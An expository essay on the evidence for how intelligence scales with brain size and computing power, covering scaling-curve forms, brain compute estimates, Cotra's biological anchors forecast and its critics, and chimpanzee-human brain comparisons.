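# What evidence could establish how intelligence scales with brain size and computing power

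## What it means for intelligence to scale with resources

The scaling of intelligence is the relation between a system's resources, such as brain size or computing power, and its ability to solve problems. Zoologists study it by comparing animals with brains of different sizes, psychologists by comparing people, and computer scientists by training the same kind of program at many sizes. People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) often assume a curve that links computing power to intelligence, and they often use the human brain as a reference point on it. They then have to estimate how much more intelligent a system would be if it had ten times the resources of a human brain. That question has no answer until the forecaster specifies which resource grows tenfold and how to measure the gain in intelligence.

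### The two axes

The resource goes on the horizontal axis of the graph. For a brain, it may be volume, the number of neurons (nerve cells) in the whole brain, or the number in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Zoologists also use relative measures such as the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain size by the typical size for its body weight. For a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, it is usually the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the amount of training data, the compute used in training, or the compute used to answer. Computer scientists count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

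These quantities are not interchangeable. If neurons are larger in larger brains, a brain of ten times the volume has fewer than ten times the neurons. Most of a network's parameters are strengths of connections between units, so their closer counterpart is synapses, the junctions between neurons, although *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats parameters as related to neurons. Compute can mean a total, as in training compute, or a rate, as in a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a million seconds, about twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP. No instrument measures the corresponding figures for a brain, so forecasters work from estimates.

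The measure of intelligence goes on the vertical axis. It may be an IQ score, the number of tasks an animal solves, a game-playing program's rating, or a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. All of these record performance on particular tasks, and treating any of them as intelligence in general is a further step. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a single scale of capability might not exist, because one system may beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others.

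Short reasoning puzzles hardly test how much a person has memorised, so it is not obvious why extra neurons should help with them. The essay on neuron count tentatively suggests that a small network has to use the same neurons for several concepts, and that this overlap causes fewer problems in a larger one. Even if this conjecture about the mechanism is right, it does not establish the shape of the scaling curve.

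### Curves, reference points and functional forms

A scaling curve relates a stated resource to a stated measure of intelligence, with other causes held fixed. A reference point is one system whose resources and intelligence are both treated as known. The functional form is the type of equation assumed for the curve, with a few constants to be estimated from data. Most arguments about how intelligence scales use one of three forms. In each, x is the resource, y is the measured intelligence, and a, b and c are constants.

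A power law has the equation y = a·x^b. Every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by the same factor, 10^b, and the graph is a straight line of slope b when both axes are logarithmic. If x is the resource and y is the score, an exponent b of 0.176 means that ten times the resource gives 1.5 times the score.

A logarithmic curve has the equation y = a + b·log10(x). Every tenfold increase in x adds the same amount, b, to y. If b is 25, multiplying the resource by 10 adds 25 points, and multiplying it by 100 adds 50.

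A curve that levels off may have the equation y = c − a·x^(−b), where y is the score and x is the amount of the resource. The score rises towards a ceiling, c, and each tenfold increase in x shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor. If b is 0.301, each tenfold increase halves the gap.

The table applies these constants to an invented test on which a system with one unit of the resource scores 50.

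| Form | Equation | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 50·x^0.176 | 50 | 75 | 112 | 169 |
| Logarithmic | 50 + 25·log10(x) | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| Levelling off | 100 − 50·x^(−0.301) | 50 | 75 | 87 | 94 |

All three curves pass through the same two points, at x = 1 and x = 10, and stay close between them. At x = 3.16, halfway between those points on a logarithmic axis, they give 61.2, 62.5 and 64.6. A researcher whose measurements have an error of a few points could not tell the curves apart there, but at x = 1,000 they differ by 75 points.

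Many other forms exist. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how programs improve with more training data, lists fourteen equations from earlier work. It also gives a reason to distrust the logarithm, which rises without limit. Many scores have a maximum, such as 100% correct, so a logarithm must eventually fit them badly. The same objection applies to a rising power law.

Machine learning researchers use these terms slightly differently. They call a fitted scaling curve a "scaling law", and the most popular equation, as given in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), is L = E + A·x^(−α), where L is the loss and E is a floor that no increase in x removes. A curve that covers both parameters and training data has a separate term for each, making five constants in all. Practitioners call this a power law, but it is the levelling-off form inverted, with the loss falling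 towards a floor. It gives a straight line on logarithmic axes only after E is subtracted, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, cautions that an error in the floor can distort the exponent.

### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished the two by how the numbers can be changed without altering the scale's meaning. Any change that preserves order is acceptable on an ordinal scale, but an interval scale can change only in its unit and zero point.

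The shape of a curve relating intelligence to a resource depends on the spacing between scores, which an ordinal scale does not fix. Stretching the upper part of the scale leaves every ranking unchanged but can make a flattening curve climb steeply. Ordinal scores can therefore show only whether systems with more of the resource rank higher.

Stevens described intelligence tests as "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". Makers of IQ tests convert raw scores so that the population's scores form a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. The spacing of IQ points therefore depends on a convention about how scores should be distributed in a human population. Scores for machines can depend on a similar choice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places AI models on one capability scale by assuming that accuracy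 on each benchmark, or standard test, follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, so the distances between models depend on that assumption.

The functional forms also require different kinds of scale on the vertical axis. A logarithmic curve or one that levels off needs an interval scale. A power law multiplies scores, so it needs what Stevens called a ratio scale, one with a true zero. Volume, parameter count and FLOP all have a true zero, but IQ does not, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the IQ scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a ratio scale for machines, in bits, on which each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search that a problem may require. By definition, such a scale is logarithmic in the amount of search, so a system that solved problems purely by such a search would show a logarithmic curve against compute, whatever is true of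 intelligence.

### Three relations under one name

The claim that intelligence grows with resources can refer to any of three relations, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The relation closest to the forecaster's question is how intelligence changes when resources increase but the design stays the same. For language models, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) makes this precise by defining a scaled model family as a set of models that differ only in their number of parameters and their number of training tokens, the pieces of text on which they train. Giving a model more compute when it answers also counts as adding resources to the same design, since neither the design nor the learning changes. Comparisons between species are less clean, because species with brains of different sizes usually also differ in brain organisation, body and way of life.

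Adding resources while also improving the design is different from adding resources alone, because the new design has its own scaling curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares two designs using a compute-equivalent gain, f(C). The new design, trained with compute C/f(C), matches the old one trained with C. Suppose f is 10 at every level of compute. The new design then needs 10^20 FLOP where the old one needed 10^21, and on a logarithmic compute axis the whole curve shifts left by a factor of ten without changing shape. If f grows with C, the slope or shape changes as well, and no single number describes the gain.

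Forecasters often include better designs on the horizontal axis as "effective compute", the extra compute that would have produced the same gain with unchanged algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this measure but concedes that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension. The measure leaves out differences between small and large scales, and it does not distinguish reducing the compute needed for an existing capability from reaching a new one. Comparisons with the brain face a larger difficulty because a computer program and a human brain have different designs, so a program with ten times the brain's computing speed is not a point further along the brain's scaling curve.

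In the third relation, resources and learning increase together. A person knows more at thirty than at ten, with a brain of about the same volume. In machine learning the two causes are easily conflated, because a language model's training compute is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. Ten times the training compute can mean ten times the parameters, ten times the text, or about 3.2 times each. A curve plotted against training compute therefore mixes the effects of size and learning, and its shape depends on how the developers divided the increase.

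### Comparing existing systems and changing the resource

A researcher can compare existing systems, such as species, people or published AI models, to see whether those with more of the resource score higher, or run an experiment that changes only the resource. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define what the experiment estimates as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for the same training recipe. A recipe is everything the developer controls, including architecture and data. A comparison of existing systems gives that difference only if nothing else that affects the outcome varies along with the resource.

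Comparisons of intelligence across different levels of a resource usually have a confounder, a cause that changes along with the resource and could produce the apparent effect. König and colleagues single out calendar time as a prominent confounder for AI models. Newer models have newer architectures, but developers have also tuned the training data more closely to the benchmarks, so we can't tell from a gain over the years which change produced it. Newer models have also tended to be larger, so calendar time confounds compute in much the same way. Body size, diet and common ancestry can confound comparisons among animals.

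Experiments deal with confounders much better than comparisons of existing systems do, but they are affordable mostly at small sizes, while forecasters care about large ones. König and colleagues stress that small experiments alone cannot establish whether their results hold at a larger scale, and that finding out requires further experiments at that scale. Comparisons of existing systems often cover a wider range of sizes, but their results are frequently more doubtful.

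### Five questions for any body of evidence

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that they often omit details needed to reproduce their results. It offers a checklist that includes the number of models, their range of sizes, the form of the equation and its validation. Five similar questions can help readers judge scaling curves for both brains and programs.

1. How many independent points are there? A form with two free constants will pass through almost any two points, so the third point is the first that can count against it. Points are not independent merely because they are separate entries in a table. Closely related species inherit much from a common ancestor, and successive snapshots of one program in training share the same data and the same random start.

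2. Over what range of the resource? Orders of magnitude are the natural unit here, and a common rule of thumb asks for about two of them on both axes before anyone speaks of a power law. Reading a fitted curve outside the range of its data is extrapolation, and a close fit inside the range does little to protect it. In an example with synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei produced two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two disagreed by a factor of about 75 on the compute needed to reach the same loss.

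3. With what held fixed? The answer should cover design and learning as well as the likely confounders, and it should make clear whether the researchers changed the resource themselves or compared systems that they found.

4. On what scale? If the measure only ranks systems, the evidence can support a direction but not a shape. If it is an interval scale, one should ask what fixes the intervals, and whether they keep their meaning beyond the systems for which the test was designed.

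5. Has anyone tested the curve on new data? The test is to fit the curve to some of the systems, predict the rest, and then look. For a forecast the most telling cases are larger than any in the original fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* judges a scaling law in this way, by whether it predicts unseen runs at the scale where people will make decisions, and gives little weight to the elegance of the formula.

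## The human brain as a single reference point

For most of the history of computing, the human brain was the only known system with broad, human-level intelligence. AI forecasters have therefore used it as a reference point, estimating how much computation it performs and asking when machines will be able to perform as much.

### Estimates of the brain's computing speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand its function fairly well, and robot vision programs perform a similar task. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the retina detects edges and motion at a million places in an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would need 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9, instructions per second to match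 the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Multiplying by volume assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computation as a cubic centimetre of retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up the same retina figure of 10^9 by neuron count and got 10^13. Changing the scaling method therefore changed the brain estimate by a factor of ten.

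Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3×10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec argued in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* that Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would match Deep Blue's computing power. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

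From the falling price of computing, Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach his earlier figure of 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, a single Nvidia V100 chip at roughly that price could perform about 10^14 simple operations per second, but no program with human-level ability had appeared. Moravec's figure is a speed at which a finished mind might run. It doesn't cover how to find the right program or what training one would require.

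Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a much more thorough attempt for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. One method counts the brain's working parts. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain.

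Another method, a more careful version of Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain whose function machines can already imitate. A third derives an upper bound of around 10^21 from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Carlsmith only briefly discussed the remaining method, which looks at how much information neurons send one another.

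Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%. Both judgements assume the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create. They concern how much computing power is enough, and the minimum could be lower because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

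So the horizontal position of the human point is uncertain by at least four orders of magnitude, even if we consider only the method that counts synaptic signals. A machine that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second might have the computing speed of a thousand brains, or of a tenth of one. The vertical position is also imprecise, because people differ from one another and "human level" is a different height on each task. For example, people are very poor at calculating but very good at judging other people's moods.

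### What one point can fix

Even if we knew the human brain's resources and intelligence score exactly, that single point would not tell us how intelligence scales with resources. Let x be a system's resources as a multiple of the human brain's, and let y be its intelligence score on a scale with a true zero, where the human score is 1. The power law y = x^b passes through the human point for every value of b, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

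| Exponent b | x = 0.1 | x = 1 (human) | x = 10 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.26 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

Depending on the curve, a system with ten times the brain's resources would score 26% higher than a human, about three times as high, or ten times as high. The human point gives no reason to prefer any of these curves. Assuming that a system with no resources has no intelligence doesn't narrow the choice, because every curve in the table also passes through zero. A curve that levels off just above the human level would fit too. If the ceiling were 1.05 times the human score, no increase in resources could raise the score more than 5% above a human's.

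Uncertainty about the brain's computing power adds to the problem. Even if the exponent were known to be 0.5, the estimated score of a machine running at 10^16 FLOP per second would vary by a factor of 100, from 32 times the brain's score if the brain runs at 10^13 to 0.32 times if it runs at 10^17.

The brain shows that human-level ability is possible with about these resources, given the right design and the right learning. This counts against the view that general intelligence must need vastly more computation than any machine could perform. The condition about design and learning matters, though, because a data centre, unlike the brain, doesn't come with either.

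Human-level intelligence may not require as much computing power as the brain has. By Moravec's estimates, Deep Blue played chess at the champion's level with a thirtieth of that power, and some other design might need less than a brain for everything else too. The size of human brains isn't evidence of a ceiling on intelligence either. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, which limits brain size in a foraging animal but has no bearing on how a larger system would perform. To estimate how steeply intelligence rises with brain size or computing power, we need at least one more system, such as the chimpanzee, or better, a family of systems that share a design and differ in size.

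### How Cotra turned the brain into a forecast

The most elaborate forecast based on the brain is Ajeya Cotra's long draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then when that much compute would become affordable.

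Her preferred estimates, which she called the neural network hypotheses, use one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the model's computation per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to take in as much data as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points it needs to learn from. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

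Cotra derived F from the brain by taking 10^15 FLOP per second as her central estimate of the brain's speed and multiplying it by ten, because she thought the designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain's. An informal comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts also suggested lower efficiency, since the artificial versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

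The estimate of P comes mostly from machine learning. In existing networks, each parameter takes part in about 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input. Cotra assumed 0.1 to 10 inputs per second and checked this range against the firing rates of synapses, human reading speed, and human reaction times. Dividing 10^16 operations per second by the product of these two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

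K and α also come from machine learning research on how much data networks need as they grow. α describes how the amount of data a model needs changes with the model's size. It is not the slope of a scaling curve for intelligence, and it can't be used to predict how much cleverer a larger model will be.

H comes from neither field, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. H is about a second if a model can learn nearly everything useful by predicting the next word. It could be years if the model must acquire abilities that play out over years, such as learning a complex new skill. H was also years long for natural selection, because each result took a generation. Cotra allowed values from one second to 32 years, divided into short, medium and long horizons.

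In the medium case, H is about 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, so F × H is about 3×10^20 FLOP for each data point. Cotra's median for the total is 3×10^34 FLOP, which implies roughly 10^14 data points. Together they would contain about 3×10^18 seconds of experience, or three billion lifetimes of 32 years, while a person needs only one.

Three other hypotheses rely on biology in different ways. The table gives Cotra's median for each of the six, with her weights as summarised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends.

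| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain speed and bytes in the genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed | 10^38 | 20% |
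| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. Cotra calculated the evolution figure by assuming that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that a typical animal did no more computing than a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second), and that this continued for 10^16 seconds. The genome hypothesis replaces the estimate of P with 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in human DNA. She doubted this hypothesis because a mouse has a genome of the same size. It also implied that a mouse-scale program that learned new video games as well as a person would have cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet no such program existed.

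Cotra also used the absence of transformative AI as evidence. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. She reasoned that if this were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She therefore set the probability of requirements below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP.

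She converted compute into a date by projecting the price of computing, companies' willingness to spend, and progress in algorithms. Epoch AI reports the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These probabilities concern only when developers cross a single threshold. The method was not designed to estimate how a model with ten times the required compute would compare with one that only just met the requirement.

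### The lifetime figure and real training runs

The lifetime hypothesis uses the brain as a reference point most directly, and developers have since tested its simplest version. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Google's language model PaLM passed that total in 2022, with about 2.5×10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers now seldom publish such figures, but outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about 2×10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes, and its GPT-4.5 (2025) above 10^26, or more than 100 lifetimes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a growth rate for compute of 3.6 times a year, based on Epoch's data. If compute has continued to grow at that rate from PaLM's level, the largest runs of 2026 use about 4×10^26 FLOP.

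These runs show that a human lifetime's worth of compute, spent on the designs developers actually had, was not enough for transformative AI. If it had been, GPT-4 would have transformed the economy in 2023. There is more dispute about how far the newest models fall short of human ability, but the argument depends only on GPT-4.

Cotra had expected this and did not rely on the raw figure. She raised her median by a factor of 1,000, which she admitted was somewhat arbitrary, and excluding low values raised it further, to about 10^28. One of her reasons was that existing programs learned far less efficiently than people. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another was that babies may be born with built-in expectations about faces, language and physical objects. A child's learning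 builds on what evolution has already produced, and the lifetime total leaves out the computation that went into producing it.

Her adjusted median of 10^28 FLOP is still above all of these estimates, so they do not refute it. They also do not show that 10^24 FLOP is too little for every design, since a brain presumably manages with about that much and a program that learned as efficiently might too. Even the comparison in lifetimes depends on how fast the brain computes. If it runs at 10^17 FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4 used only a fifth of that. If it runs at 10^13, a lifetime comes to 10^22 FLOP, which GPT-3 had already passed in 2020.

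A training run that uses as many FLOP as a human brain does in a lifetime may also differ from the brain in both size and amount of experience. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, around a thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain, but far more training data offset its smaller size.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do. He mainly objected that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect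 AGI when a computer reaches the brain's FLOP.

Yudkowsky also expected new kinds of algorithm to upset any calculation based on the current ones, just as extrapolation could not have produced an aeroplane before somebody worked out how to build one. *Biological Anchors* (2022), an earlier review on Astral Codex Ten, partly accepted both arguments but concluded that they mostly add uncertainty. Yudkowsky went further, arguing that Cotra's dates were too late because, if the existing approach would pay off only in the 2050s, people would find a better one before then.

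Cotra's defenders replied that he was attacking assumptions she had not made, since she did not claim that a machine must learn as the brain does. Her estimates of the compute needed range from that of a single human lifetime to that of all of evolution, with most of the probability in between, and they shift downwards over time as algorithms improve. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to AI. A cleverer method would need less compute, so the amount needed for this one can serve as a soft upper bound.

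This is a fair defence of the report as a rough budget, but it makes the brain a much weaker reference point. If better algorithms can change the requirement by many orders of magnitude, the requirement depends at least as much on the algorithms as on the brain.

Later events have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has appeared, and progress has continued to come largely from compute, as Cotra assumed. The retrospective acknowledges a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more compute while answering, but treats it as too small to overturn the framework. Yet Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late, since a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

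The retrospective traces that error mainly to algorithmic progress. Cotra had based her estimate mostly on one study of image-recognition programs, then lowered the study's rate, and she said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. She assumed algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but by Epoch's figures the rate was 3.0. With hardware growth included, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while her model had implied 3.6. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model had a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

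None of these corrections involved the brain. Cotra estimates that a tenfold error in F changes the training requirement by a factor of about 100, because a model with a higher F also has more parameters and needs more data. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, it increases by a factor of 100 in about two years. Mistakes about the brain therefore change the forecast date fairly little, and much less than mistakes about the pace of machine learning do.

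That robustness does not answer Yudkowsky's objection, which was to using the brain at all. Epoch AI later criticised the model for having so many free variables that it allowed a very broad range of possible requirements. The anchors' medians ran from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so at least one was likely to fall near the truth whether or not biology was relevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one would barely have changed the forecast, and leaves open whether Cotra's weighted average succeeded by design or by luck.

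## From chimpanzee to human: two points and a fossil record

After the human brain, the obvious second data point is the chimpanzee brain. Chimpanzees are our closest living relatives and are similar to us in body size, but their brains are only a quarter to a third as large. Unlike chimpanzees, people have learned algebra and landed on the Moon. Some participants in debates about how fast AI will improve conclude from this comparison that intelligence rises steeply with resources. They argue that if a brain three to four times as large made so much difference, a program with three to four times the compute might make a similar leap, and the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by about that factor every year.

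The argument relies on two assumptions: that extra size produced the extra ability while the brain's design stayed much the same, and that feats like the Moon landing measure the intelligence of individuals. Critics have disputed both.

### Sizes and neuron counts

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's about 1,500, or about 3.75 times as much. Brain tissue is only slightly denser than water, so the volumes in cubic centimetres are nearly the same numbers.

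The ratio is smaller if the resource is the number of neurons. Many recent counts use a method that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed with Roberto Lent. Researchers break brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and count the nuclei that belong to neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the average human brain has 86 billion neurons, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives 28 billion for the whole chimpanzee brain, but she predicted that figure from the brain's size.

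There is an actual count of neurons in the chimpanzee's cortex, though only from one animal. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) sampled 742 places in one hemisphere and estimated that it held 3.7 billion neurons, or 7.4 billion if doubled for both hemispheres. A fifth of the neurons were in the primary visual cortex, which occupied only a tenth of the surface, so even a cortical count includes many cells that do early visual processing.

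| Resource | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 400 g | 1,500 g | 3.8 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion (predicted) | 86 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 7.4 billion (one animal) | 16 billion | 2.2 |

The number of neurons in the human cortex is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, individuals differed by 100% or more. Depending on which average is right, people have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as the one chimpanzee.

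### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's work bears on whether chimpanzee and human brains share a design. She and her colleagues compared brain mass with neuron count in several primate species and found a power law with an exponent of 1.056, so a primate brain with ten times the neurons is about 11 times as heavy. Among rodents the exponent is 1.55, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as heavy. The rodent exponent is higher because rodents with more neurons also have larger neurons.

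Herculano-Houzel fitted the primate rule without any human data and then used it to predict the number of neurons in the human brain. By that rule, a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons, and the human count was 86 billion, about 7% lower. This tested the rule on new data beyond the range of the original fit, and few claims about brain scaling have passed such a test. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that our abilities may come simply from having so many neurons. Elephants have larger brains, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5% of an African elephant's neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

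The rule fits the human cortex less well. It predicts 25 billion cortical neurons, and the actual count of 16 billion is about a third lower, which Herculano-Houzel describes as slightly below expectations. More importantly, the rule relates mass to cell numbers, not to intelligence, and two brains that follow it perfectly could still be wired differently.

Anatomists disagree about how much the layout changed. Preuss (2014), in *Ask an Expert*, attributes most of the size difference between chimpanzees and people to the association cortex, a group of regions that supports language and problem solving. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's old figures, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in people and 17% in chimpanzees. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*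 (2016) found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both people and other primates. Brodmann measured the region's share of tissue and the 2016 paper measured its share of neurons, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but only Brodmann's figures suggest that evolution favoured this region.

*We've finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp's*, in Science Focus, describes a comparison of brain scans from people, chimpanzees and macaques, in which the human prefrontal cortex was more connected to the rest of the brain. So although the design was similar in cell numbers, the connections probably differed, and nobody knows how much those differences contribute to intelligence.

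### Fitting a curve to two species

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the design really was the same. On a scale with a true zero, give the chimpanzee an intelligence of 1 and the human an intelligence of A, and let R be the human brain's resources divided by the chimpanzee's. If the scaling curve is a power law, then A = R^b, and the exponent is

b = log A / log R

Nobody has measured A, so this does not measure the exponent. The table shows the exponent for three guesses at A and the three ratios given earlier.

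| How much more intelligent people are (A) | b, from brain mass | b, from all neurons | b, from cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 times | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

With the lowest of the three human cortical counts, 10.2 billion, the middle row of the last column would be 7.2 instead of 3.0. The two species differ by only about half an order of magnitude on the horizontal axis, and by less than that in cortical neurons, so a small error in R causes a large error in the exponent.

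The power law was itself an assumption. If A is 10 and brain mass is the resource, the following curves all pass exactly through the points for both species. The last column extends each curve to a brain ten times as heavy as a human's.

| Form | Chimpanzee | Human | Ten times human mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off, with a ceiling of 11 | 1 | 10 | just under 11 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 10 | 26 |
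| Power law | 1 | 10 | 550 |
| Exponential | 1 | 10 | 2×10^13 |

Herculano-Houzel proposed something like the exponential curve. She noted that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and people about three times as many as gorillas, but warned against assuming that each step brings a threefold gain in ability. Because neurons work in combination, she expected ability to grow exponentially with their number, perhaps with thresholds at which new abilities appear. Her argument is a reason to consider an exponential curve, but she didn't have the measurements of ability needed to fit one.

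The exponent is even harder to determine if we don't assume that chimpanzee and human brains have the same design. If people are ten times as intelligent as chimpanzees, and a better design alone would have made them five times as intelligent, then size contributed only a factor of two, and the exponent for brain mass falls from 1.7 to 0.5. If the better design accounts for the whole factor of ten, the exponent is zero. Comparing the two species can't distinguish these cases, because we have no example of a human-sized brain with a chimpanzee's wiring.

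### Yudkowsky's reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of Cotra's forecast, expects AI to improve itself very rapidly once it becomes capable enough. Evidence that intelligence rises steeply with brain size would support that view, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, did not claim to have found any. He wrote that the fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", because he was almost certain that most of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information rather than how much tissue it has.

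He argued that becoming human must have required some change that was harder to evolve than a larger brain. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If an ape-like ancestor had needed only a brain four times as large to become human, the change should have taken much less than the roughly five million years it did take.

Research on brain development gives some support to the premise that brain size is easy to change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments with organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish. One phase of cell division in the precursors of neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human organoids and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee organoids. Small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth might explain much of the human brain's extra size.

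But a large brain needs a lot of energy, which could have slowed its growth too. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons use 516, about a quarter of the body's total, and going from an ape-sized brain to a human one would have taken about 360 more kilocalories a day. She doubts that great apes could get this much more energy from their present diet, and thinks that cooking, which lets an animal extract more energy from food in less time, may have made the increase possible. If she is right, larger brains might have been useful long before our ancestors could get enough energy to support them, and the slow pace of brain growth would tell us little about algorithms.

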